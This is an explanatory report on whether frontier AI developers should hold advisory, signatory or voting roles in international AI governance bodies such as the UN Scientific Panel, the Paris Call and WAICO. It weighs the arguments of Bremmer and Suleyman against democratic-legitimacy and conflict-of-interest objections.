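# Technology Companies as Members of an International AI Governance Body

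## What membership means and where AI companies sit today

An international AI governance body is an organisation through which governments agree on rules for artificial intelligence and check whether developers keep them. Several exist in an early form, and governments, researchers and companies have proposed stronger ones. In the nuclear field, governments built the first weapons and reactors, so the states that negotiated the rules also knew the technology. In AI, a few companies, the frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose models, hold most of the knowledge about them and control access to them. Governments have so far decided case by case whether these companies should belong to the bodies that make rules for them, and on what terms. Their decisions range from inviting companies to a lunch to having them sign alongside a president.

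### What such a body does, and why its members are states

A governance body can do four jobs. It can set standards, such as which tests a model must pass before release. It can send inspectors to check a developer's claims against the system itself. It can collect reports of incidents and share them to warn other countries. It can also make decisions, such as adopting a rule, admitting a member or responding to a breach. Few organisations do all four. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) writes nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 governments set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, relies heavily on blacklisting countries that fall short.

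A company's role differs across the governance body's jobs. Standard-setters need the knowledge of companies' engineers. Incident reports mostly start with the company, because its staff see a failure first. Inspectors, though, examine the company itself, and a vote gives it power over its competitors and the public. Someone can therefore consistently support having companies on a technical committee and oppose having them on the council that votes.

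Members of international organisations are normally states. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), for example, has 194 member states, and observers attend the annual meetings where members review its work and negotiate new rules, according to WIPO's *产权组织成员国大会第六十六届系列会议决定一览* (2025), a summary of that year's decisions. Membership is normally limited to states partly because of their legal powers. They conclude treaties, pass laws and can fine or close a business on their territory. It is also because a government represents, however imperfectly, everyone who lives under it, including people who never buy an AI product, whereas a company's directors answer to its owners. The best-known exception is the International Labour Organization, where delegates of employers and workers vote alongside governments.

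### Forms of participation

A company can hold several positions between staying outside a governance body and voting in it. The table lists them from fewest to most formal rights. Statutes vary, so the entries give the usual terms.

| Form | Information | Speech | Vote | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted party | What the body publishes or sends out with its questions | Answers when the body asks | None | None |
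| Observer | Meeting papers and open debates | Usually may speak or submit papers | None | Rules of the meeting |
| Expert adviser | Drafts and evidence on the subject of the advice | Speaks as an individual, not for an employer | At most on the wording of the advice | Disclosure of interests, often confidentiality |
| Signatory | What the signatories agree to share | Often a say in the drafting | None, unless the declaration creates a body | Whatever the text promises, rarely with a penalty |
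| Member without a vote | Most of what full members receive | A standing right to speak | None | The body's rules, often a fee |
| Full member | All members' papers | A standing right to speak and propose | Yes | The body's rules and its decisions, including those the member opposed |

Influence does not always follow this order. An expert adviser who drafts a report may shape a later treaty more than a signatory who does little beyond signing. Observers have a deliberately modest role. According to the WTO's *Committee on Trade-Related Investment Measures* page, observer status is meant to let other intergovernmental organisations "follow discussions therein on matters of direct interest to them".

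Organisations also use these labels loosely. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, lists the Chinese developer MiniMax as an observer in its list of programme participants, *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025). The United Nations University's *Private Sector* list includes SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, as a "member" of the university's Global AI Network, alongside a casino operator and an education group. Neither title brings a vote on rules for AI. This report calls a participant a "full member" only if it has a standing seat and a vote in the body's decisions.

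A treaty cannot bind a company in the way it binds a state. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) covers agreements between states, and a company cannot become a party to one. Instead, states promise one another to impose a duty, and each then imposes it through national law on the companies within its jurisdiction. Banking works in a similar way without a treaty. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) points out that national regulators enforced the Basel III standards on how much capital a bank must hold, so these internationally agreed standards were not voluntary in practice.

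A company can also owe duties to an international body by contract, without being a member. Mining companies that explore the deep seabed, for example, sign contracts with the International Seabed Authority, an intergovernmental body. A signed declaration is weaker than membership or a contract because it relies mostly on the company's concern for its reputation, unless a national regulator treats breaking it as deceiving customers.

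Membership and legal duty therefore don't always go together. Banks have no seat where governments set the Basel rules, but they must still obey them. States can also bind AI companies without their consent, so the wish to bind them is not a reason to give them seats. People who favor seats for them mostly cite the companies' knowledge, while opponents mostly cite their motives.

### The information gap and capture

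The information gap is the difference between what a company knows about its systems and what a regulator knows. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that officials and experts at a July 2026 dialogue on AI cooperation complained that outsiders see little of how frontier developers handle risk internally, beyond the model cards (short documents that accompany a model's release) and safety frameworks that the companies choose to publish. One participant found this more alarming after a breach of internal data and credentials at the AI company Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests of unreleased models. Under a US executive order of June 2026, a developer may voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but by then the developer's own staff have worked with the model for much longer.

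Capture occurs when a public body's decisions shift toward the interests of those it regulates and away from the public's. It can happen without bribery. Suppose governments and AI companies agree to write common standards, and the companies limit the work to technical matters such as how a model connects to outside software. Access to computing power, competition and audits of company conduct are then never discussed. Brookings warns that governments could in this way seem to act while companies enjoyed "the appearance of accountability but without substance". Brookings was forecasting a process that had not started, so its warning illustrates how capture could happen but does not show how companies would behave.

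Capture often works through a conflict of interest, which is a financial or professional stake that could bias someone's judgement on a decision. Having such a stake does not prove bias. Brookings discloses below that same commentary that Google and Meta are among its donors, yet the commentary is not favourable to either. Disclosure lets readers take the stake into account, and most arrangements that bring company staff into public bodies rely on it in some form.

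### Company staff at the United Nations

The United Nations has mostly brought in people from companies as expert advisers. In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres formed an advisory body of 39 members from government, universities and industry to recommend how the world should govern AI. Its chairs were Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google. ETCentric's *Google, Microsoft, Sony Tapped for UN AI Governance Board* (2023) reported that the body also had members from Microsoft, Sony, Hugging Face and OpenAI. The body had little power, but observers expected its advice to influence the design of any future UN agency for AI.

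Its members sat in a personal capacity and did not represent their organisations. The United Nations' final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024; Chinese edition *治理人工智能，助力造福人类*), states this rule at the front and adds that its wording implies no endorsement by the members' employers. The rule stops a company from claiming a member's seat as its own. It also means that a body of this kind gets expertise from companies but no commitments, so Google took on no duty when Manyika put his name to the recommendations. An executive who speaks only for himself is still paid by his company, so the rule does not remove his financial interest.

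The General Assembly then created two institutions in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, though neither is quite permanent. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence on what AI can do and what risks it brings but does not make rules. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026 by an overwhelming vote, with the United States strongly objecting, according to *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), a news report reposted by LexisNexis. Under the resolution, members serve in a personal capacity for three years, no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and they must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

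Researchers employed by AI companies may sit on the Panel if they declare their employer. The limit of two members per affiliation keeps any single company from filling the Panel with its staff, but several companies with similar interests could still hold many seats between them. Outsiders have already questioned these safeguards. In July 2026, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in the title of a Tech Policy Press article that the Panel's preliminary report "does not establish its independence".

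The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political half of the pair. States lead it on formally equal terms. Companies take part as stakeholders, alongside civil society and universities, which puts them somewhere between a consulted party and an observer. After months of consultations, the Dialogue met for two days in Geneva in July 2026. The co-chairs, ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, wrote in their summary, published on 8 September, that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone". New York University's Center on International Cooperation argues in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the Dialogue's universality gives it legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 and is the last that the current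 mandate covers.

In the consultations, governments ranked capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure) first, while nearly every other group of participants ranked safety first, according to Brookings. This suggests that a body made up only of states would start with a different agenda than one that included other groups. It is unclear how much of the preference for safety came from companies, because the other groups also included campaigners and academics.

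Company heads come closest to sitting as equals with heads of government on the AI for Good Global Commission, which has little to do with controlling frontier models. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce and the head of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched it on 2 July 2026. Its roughly 44 members include leaders of Estonia, Singapore and Nigeria as well as Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Manyika. At its first meeting, six days later, the commission made connecting the 2.2 billion people still offline its priority. Governments and companies want much the same thing on that subject, more users, so giving companies seats poses little risk to the public.

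### The Evian lunch and the Paris Call

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, has no founding treaty, and only governments are members, though the European Union also attends. Its leaders invited AI executives to a working lunch on 17 June 2026, during their summit in Evian, France. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral and Alexandr Wang of Meta attended. In the terms above, they were consulted parties, although few consulted parties get such direct access to government leaders.

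The companies proposed sharing some oversight with governments through common standards. Hassabis asked for a standards body led by the United States that would work closely with other democracies, and Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter" into different national rules. Altman, by contrast, told them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Brookings considers the proposal self-serving because one set of rules is cheaper for a company than many. It still recommends that the G7 accept the proposal, provided that governments and civil society help write the standards and that the standards are enforceable. Companies would then help write rules that governments oversee, which is much less than the shared oversight they asked for. The industry is also planning its own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

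Five months later, some of the same companies joined governments in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, on 9 November to agree on the text. The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, names six states, ten companies and four civil society groups, and notes that the statement remains open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the latest dated list, from 10 November, with nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral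 AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). The Dutch list omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list, without explanation.

The wording also changed slightly. The Canadian version names transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas that need urgent results. The Dutch version and the host's, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add verification.

Under the full text, developers of frontier models commit to:

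- disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks;
- build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use;
- support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk";
- work on a clear governance structure with independent oversight, and recognise the need for reporting lines that protect their own researchers.

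All signatories, including states, agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a common format and to share warnings of serious incidents. They also promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Governments commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels.

Of the promises, outside evaluation would do most to narrow the information gap, but it is promised only "where appropriate" and must be consistent with existing practices and arrangements. A developer that allows no outside evaluation could plausibly claim to have kept this promise. The promise about national standards is firmer, but its effect depends on what each country's authorities require. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, The Next Web), and the text indeed contains no shared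 limit on risk.

The Call also creates no voting body, council, secretariat or decision procedure. Its closest step toward an institution is a commitment to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing incident reports. Signing it therefore gave companies no role beyond that of signatory. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did China or the United States, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. These absences matter because a declaration applies only to those who choose to join it, whereas a state can apply its rules to every company on its market.

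### The United States, China and a world body

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, disagree about whether a world body should exist. Officials in the Trump administration have indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI. The administration's objection to the Scientific Panel in February is consistent with that position, as is its June executive order, which sets up voluntary access to new models and expressly disclaims any mandatory licence. The administration prefers coalitions that it leads. Its Pax Silica initiative, a non-binding declaration on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026, according to Brookings. Still, before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials said they would explore a regular channel with China on AI.

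Just before the leaders met on that visit, OpenAI took a different position from its own government. Chris Lehane, the company's vice-president of global affairs, told reporters in Washington on 13 May that it would support a global body led by the US with China as a member. He said the body might resemble the IAEA and could grow out of links between the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and other countries' AI safety institutes. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), Lehane spoke of countries as the participants and did not ask for a company seat, so OpenAI's public support for a world body is not evidence that it wants a vote in one.

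China supports a world body and has founded an organisation for the purpose. In a paper for a UN commission in November 2025, China (2025) resubmitted its Global AI Governance Initiative, which treats AI governance as a common task for all countries and calls on them to build open, fair and effective mechanisms through dialogue. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and representatives of 29 states, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian states among the signatories. Membership has since grown to 38. China was the first to ratify the agreement, 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua on 9 November in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*,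 and its foreign ministry said work to bring the organisation into operation was continuing.

WAICO's early tasks are training, joint research and matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it. They do not include inspecting frontier developers. Participants in the Brookings dialogue thought WAICO was "more of an optics exercise" and remarked on the absence of Western members. They also saw few African members, which seems inconsistent with the list in SESEC's overview, *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, where 13 of the 37 members are African states. SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese standardisation.

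In July 2025, *China's WAICO proposal and the reordering of global AI governance* (Xu, 2025), an opinion piece by a Beijing commentator for the state broadcaster CGTN, praised the plan for its "inclusion of corporate voting rights" and described a royalty on commercial AI revenues that would pay for a compensation fund. The piece cited no document, so the voting rights may have been in an early draft or may never have been on offer. Neither the voting rights nor the royalty appears in SESEC's summary of the agreement that governments signed. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation, and any state may join. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council may grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations, but companies are not on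 that list. It may also set up working groups, which are probably the only way a Chinese or foreign developer could take part in WAICO.

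## The case for giving companies seats

WAICO's founders left companies off even its list of possible observers. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had argued three years earlier, in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), that a body that excluded companies would fail.

### What Bremmer and Suleyman proposed

Bremmer and Suleyman write that, outside China, a handful of companies decide what AI models can do, who may use them and where, and that these companies alone understand most of what they are building. They call the result a "technopolar" order, in which technology companies hold, within their own domains, the kind of power that once belonged to states. They describe this power as a form of sovereignty, though not in the traditional sense, because companies do not act on behalf of citizens as states do. They would not give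 companies the same rights as states, but they argue that companies should attend international summits as parties and sign any agreements on AI.

Suleyman had a conflict of interest because he was running Inflection AI, a developer that would probably have been one of the signatories. The essay discloses his role. It also calls for measures that would cost such a company money, including licences, audits with direct access to models, and a duty on developers to prove that their systems are reasonably safe. The essay is therefore more than a plea for light regulation, although an established developer can bear these costs more easily than a newcomer.

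The essay lists five principles for governance. It should be precautionary, preventing harm before it occurs, and agile enough to change as the technology does. It should be inclusive, bringing in everyone whose cooperation the rules need. It should be "impermeable", with no country or leading developer left outside, because a single dangerous model could do harm everywhere. It should also be targeted, with different tools for different risks. The case for company seats rests mainly on inclusiveness, but impermeability makes company participation more important, since the system would have a gap wherever a developer was absent.

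Bremmer and Suleyman then propose three institutions. One is a scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. They want it to be independent and do not mention seats for companies. Two months later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out a plan for such a body. Its seven authors included Suleyman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Suleyman's article *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* lists questions for the panel, such as which models exist, what they can do and where they might be in three years. Developers would have to supply many of the answers. The UN's Scientific Panel now does some of this work.

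Another institution would manage the rivalry between the United States and China, with a third party policing limits on advanced chips and data centres. The essay treats this as a matter between states, but in a video about the essay, Bremmer said he also wanted the two countries' leading technology companies in the conversation.

The last is a Geotechnology Stability Board, which would respond to emergencies. If someone posted an extremely dangerous model online, the Board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so. It is based on the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators watch for threats to the financial system. The essay says only that the new Board would "engage directly with the private sector". This need not mean membership, since large banks deal with the Financial Stability Board without sitting on it. But in his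 video, Bremmer described a group of "both national and technology actors" responding together, which sounds much more like membership.

Bremmer and Suleyman would also limit the power a seat would give companies. States would keep a final veto and decide some matters alone, and Bremmer said that a place at the table "doesn't mean tech companies get equal votes", which leaves open whether they would have a smaller vote or none. In *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) urged governments to make companies parties to international agreements. Companies cannot join an ordinary treaty, so this would take a declaration, a contract or a new kind of instrument.

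Advocates of giving companies seats argue that a governance body cannot work without the companies' cooperation, because companies control the technology, have the knowledge needed to write workable rules, and are the only ones who can apply those rules inside their systems. Advocates also argue that companies are more likely to follow rules they helped to make, and that excluding them leads them to exert influence in private.

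### Control of the technology

Industry built 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Universities working alone built one. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11. The research group Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, based on technical advances, historical importance or citations, so the figures don't cover all AI development.

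Spending is similarly lopsided. The US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*. The comparison is rough, because the years differ and the private figure covers more than research. *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, from the University of California institute IGCC, points out that with the internet, by contrast, the state moved first while private capital held back.

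In spring 2026, European governments depended on Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model that officials feared attackers could use to exploit flaws in key computer systems. The company chose who could test it through a programme called Project Glasswing. "We are not confident that everybody should have access right now," it said, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. European Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Within days, Anthropic told the Commission that it would give access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, the first EU body to get the model, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

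Critics answer that companies have this control only as long as states allow it. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU's AI Act, said the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the market. If it had, the company would have faced binding obligations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Gabriela Ramos, in *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI*, argues more generally that countries can use market access as leverage. *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* (2026), a law review article, finds that states often reassert their authority after private actors gain a larger role.

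Bremmer has revised his view. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025), he wrote that governments had begun to take back control through export bans and industrial policy, and that China had completely reined in its technology sector. In the United States, he saw corporate and state power fusing. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) also treats companies and states as entangled, which makes it hard to say that either holds sovereignty over AI.

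Advocates can reply that law is slow. Bremmer and Suleyman noted that the EU took a decade or more to put rules for older digital technologies in place. Market access also gives leverage only to governments whose markets a company would hate to lose, and most countries have no such market. This is a fair defence of the claim that companies control AI for now, which is all the argument needs. But "sovereignty" is too strong a word for that control, because a large state can take it back by passing a law and so has little reason to offer companies a vote in exchange.

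### The knowledge that rules need

New York University researchers describe the problem as a mismatch between authority and capability. Governments make the rules, but companies make the decisions that determine what AI can do and how risky it is, and no stable arrangement connects the two. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, a policy brief for the UN's Global Dialogue, blames three false assumptions:

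- that there is a unified "private sector" to engage with;
- that regulators can see what happens during frontier development;
- that existing forms of participation give them enough transparency for oversight.

The brief warns that a disconnect between governments and companies harms both. It proposes no institution, on the grounds that designing one before agreeing on the diagnosis could reproduce the same weaknesses. The Center's second paper, *Tech at the Table* (2026), looks at how participation could support knowledge, accountability and implementation.

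Outsiders are also learning less about AI models than they used to. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data volume or training time of several of their largest models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University commentary on the Stanford report.

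In 2024, the United States required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the EU set its threshold for "systemic risk" at 10²⁵, a tenth as high. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) points out that such thresholds do not directly measure dangerous abilities and will probably need revision as developers learn to do more with the same computing power. To revise them, regulators need to know how fast this efficiency is improving, and most of the people who know best work for the companies.

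Microsoft's study came out of an October 2023 workshop on its campus with experts on international institutions. The experts wrote case studies of bodies including the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the IAEA, the IPCC, the physics laboratory CERN, the Financial Action Task Force and the Financial Stability Board. Microsoft concluded that deciding what AI governance needs to do matters more than deciding which of these bodies to copy. It listed four functions: monitoring global risks, setting common standards, building scientific consensus, and widening access to the resources for AI research. Its examples of the first are the IAEA and the Financial Stability Board, and CERN is one of its examples of the last.

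Companies take part in the scheme mostly through industry standards. These form the first layer, and domestic regulation and international governance build on them. Governments typically decide where a standard is needed, and experts from industry, universities and civil society help work out the details. Microsoft suggests that national AI safety institutes define safeguards in this way, with ICAO's technical panels as the model. It also proposes that governments require notice of highly capable models and license the companies that supply computing power. None of the institutions in its case studies gives companies a vote, and it describes industry's role in setting standards as that of an expert adviser.

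*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper with authors from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says that a standards organisation could be intergovernmental or include other stakeholders. It also suggests a partnership between governments and companies to spread access to advanced AI, with the vaccine alliance Gavi as one precedent. The scientific commission it describes, however, would be intergovernmental, with a buffer between its experts and political interests. The case for a company seat thus depends a good deal on what the body does. A developer can contribute to a partnership that distributes its models, but on a scientific panel its stake in the findings could damage their credibility.

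Giving companies seats because they know things others do not would also reward those that have cut back on disclosure. One company could not speak for the rest, either. In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found varied proposals without clear rules, as well as pushback from competitors such as Cohere. To deal with secrecy, Bremmer and Suleyman would give regulators direct access to core systems in addition to giving companies seats. But that access would reduce how much the body learns from having companies as members.

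### Applying a rule inside the system

A government can forbid AI models from helping anyone create a pathogen, but the developer's engineers have to train the model to refuse, test it and watch for ways around the refusal. If the model runs on servers the developer controls, the engineers can change it for every user at once. Developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an online interface for other software, the most common form of release. A company that belonged to a governance body could therefore promise to apply the same safeguard in every country it serves without waiting for dozens of legislatures, which few states could promise.

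Companies already use one international reporting format, although publishing a report is much easier than changing a product. Under the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, they can publish reports through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on how they manage AI risks. According to Brookings, 57 countries and one region support the effort, along with 27 international organisations and companies.

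Models that users can download are harder to control, and unrestricted downloads were the second most common form of release in 2025. Once users have a copy, they can try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot restore them. To address this, Bremmer and Suleyman suggested that the United States and China work together to build safety limits into open models before release.

A company with the power to apply a rule can also refuse to apply it. Elon Musk's company SpaceX kept Ukraine online through its Starlink satellite service after Russia's invasion in 2022, but Musk later declined to extend the service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian naval forces. Bremmer recounts that even the Pentagon could not change his mind. When a company introduces a safeguard worldwide, it also affects people whose governments never agreed to it.

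Advocates can respond that companies already make such choices without any international agreement, and that Bremmer and Suleyman's plan would at least let states veto those choices. This is a good answer on legitimacy, but it does not show that companies need a vote, because the developer's home state could order the same change by law. Company participation is therefore most valuable where the home state opposes worldwide rules, as the United States does.

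### Whether taking part makes companies comply

Bremmer and Suleyman expect that involving companies early will create "a more collaborative culture of AI governance". They write that in earlier waves of technology, governments gave companies so much freedom that the companies overstepped, and regulators then reacted harshly, which helped neither the companies nor the public. The idea is plausible, because engineers who helped write a safety test know what it is for and can point out requirements that nobody could meet. A company would also be more embarrassed to break a rule it had publicly argued for.

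There is little direct evidence, however, that companies are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Global Partners Digital's *Opening Multilateralism* (2025) argues that wider participation improves both results and legitimacy, and cites CGI.br, a Brazilian body of government and other stakeholders that has shaped internet policy since 2003. Its examples mostly concern who gets to take part in discussions. For example, more than 200 campaign groups, academics and companies gained observer status in the talks on a UN cybercrime convention, but had few chances to influence its content. None of the paper's examples compares how companies treated rules they had helped to write with how they treated other rules.

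Companies might also follow rules they helped write because they made those rules easy to follow. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves say in their later article that the businesses and technologists who control AI "have little incentive to self-regulate". They propose a system that is easy to join and has penalties for leaving, and they say voluntary pledges are no substitute for binding law. Companies would then comply largely because of the penalties, which governments can also impose on non-members. The companies' record of keeping past promises is better evidence than either side's theory.

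### Private channels and home governments

AI executives can already reach heads of government without a seat. President Trump hosted several of them for lunch at the White House on 29 September 2026, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. Austin (2026) complains in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials make high-stakes decisions in backroom meetings with no political accountability. According to PYMNTS, Sam Altman used a private lunch with leaders to call for an international forum that would set testing standards, and reporters learned what he said from an OpenAI briefing.

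Much of the bargaining over access to models happens in private too. In May 2026, OpenAI's George Osborne, a former British chancellor, wrote to the European Commission offering access to a new model that can find security flaws. The week before, Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament, as IAPP reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Giving companies seats in an international body could move some of these conversations into meetings with agendas and minutes, where smaller countries would hear what the companies ask for.

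But companies with seats could still lobby governments privately before a meeting and then vote in it. Austin wants governance that is representative, transparent and accountable, and cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction. Giving seats only to companies would do nothing for those people. Bremmer and Suleyman would also invite scientists, trade unions and civil society groups, and these groups could compare an official record with what companies say in private. Bremmer and Suleyman tell governments to guard against capture but do not explain how.

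Perhaps the largest benefit would come if companies persuaded a reluctant home government to join. Their commercial interest in a single set of rules gives them a reason to try. The US government was absent when the UN launched its Global Dialogue, but Microsoft and Meta took part, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. OpenAI has since backed a world body that includes China. So far, these companies have taken positions that differ from the US government's but have not persuaded it to follow them.

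Governments influence companies as well. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that China had closely integrated its technology companies with the state, so giving Alibaba a vote could amount to giving Beijing a second one. In his 2025 article, Bremmer described Microsoft and the data company Palantir as "national champions" that profit from close ties to the US government. He also noted that Musk had spent nearly $300 million to help return Trump to power and had then received sweeping authority within the government. If a company is close enough to its government to change that government's position, others may see the company's seat as an extra seat for the government.

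## The case for a body of states alone

If a company is close enough to its government to act as its second voice, countries without such companies lose influence. This argument for excluding companies is often confused with three others: the public cannot choose or remove a company's delegates, a regulated company would judge its own case, and a seat is hard to take back once given. The arguments should be treated separately because different rules would address them. For example, requiring companies to abstain on their own cases would still leave the public unable to choose or remove their delegates.

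Few writers defend a body of states alone outright. Most of the critics below would let companies advise, and some distrust governments nearly as much as they distrust companies. Still, giving only states a vote would be close to current practice. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that states still define AI governance, control how commitments are carried out and decide which other groups to let in, usually only for consultation.

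### Authority to decide for others

The political theorists Erman and Furendal, of Stockholm University, give the fullest version of the legitimacy argument in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*. They hold that governance is democratic to the extent that the people it affects have a say in decisions, directly or indirectly, on equal terms. They use the term "democratic agent" for someone who may decide policy on behalf of others. Voters can authorise such an agent directly, as EU citizens do when they elect the European Parliament. An authorised body can delegate its authority, as national governments do when they appoint members of the European Commission. Technology companies have been authorised in neither way, so they represent only themselves. A company that surveyed the public and accurately reported the results would still not be a democratic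 agent, because its authority would not come from the people it surveyed.

*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The paper takes the document seriously and credits Anthropic with proving that the public can take part in drafting such principles. But it distinguishes transparency from legitimacy, because publishing a rule tells people what a company decided without giving them authority over the decision.

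A possible reply is that elected governments would be delegating some of their authority to companies if they signed a treaty giving them seats. Erman and Furendal accept that states have done this for other private organisations. The Geneva Conventions, for instance, give the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor humanitarian law. Erman and Furendal think states are unlikely to delegate to technology companies, because states usually choose groups with a widely accepted moral mission, while a company's influence comes from its market position. That describes past practice and does not rule out delegation in principle. A stronger objection is that the Red Cross carries out a defined task for the states that assigned it, whereas a company with a general vote could use it to benefit its shareholders. States could ask a company to run an incident database without giving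 it a vote.

Many governments are not democratic either, and by Erman and Furendal's standard, neither a dictator's ambassador nor a company's lobbyist is a democratic agent. Excluding companies therefore does not by itself make a body democratic. States also take part unequally in AI governance. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 countries were party to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred other states were party to none.

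Giving Google a seat would not give a voice to people living under a dictatorship. The case for states can also rest on their public responsibilities. Carr (2015), in *Power Plays in Global Internet Governance*, argues that governments still have a duty to protect their citizens' interests, and that these interests vary. For example, some cultures place more value on online privacy, and others on personal accountability. This duty is a weaker basis for membership than democratic authorisation, and a bad government may ignore it, but a company has no such duty to a whole population.

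How much this matters depends on why someone values democracy, as Erman and Furendal note in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They accept that involving companies could produce better results without being more democratic. Someone who cares mainly about results could therefore support giving companies a vote if it made AI safer, and Bremmer and Suleyman's case rests largely on results. People who think that those affected have a right to decide would still reject the vote.

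### Judging one's own case

A developer with a vote can help acquit itself when the body decides whether it broke a testing rule. Requiring that developer to abstain would solve this, but abstention would not work for proposals that affect every developer, such as a requirement that all frontier developers admit auditors. If they all abstain, they cannot vote on the question they care about most, and if they all vote, the regulated companies help set their own duties.

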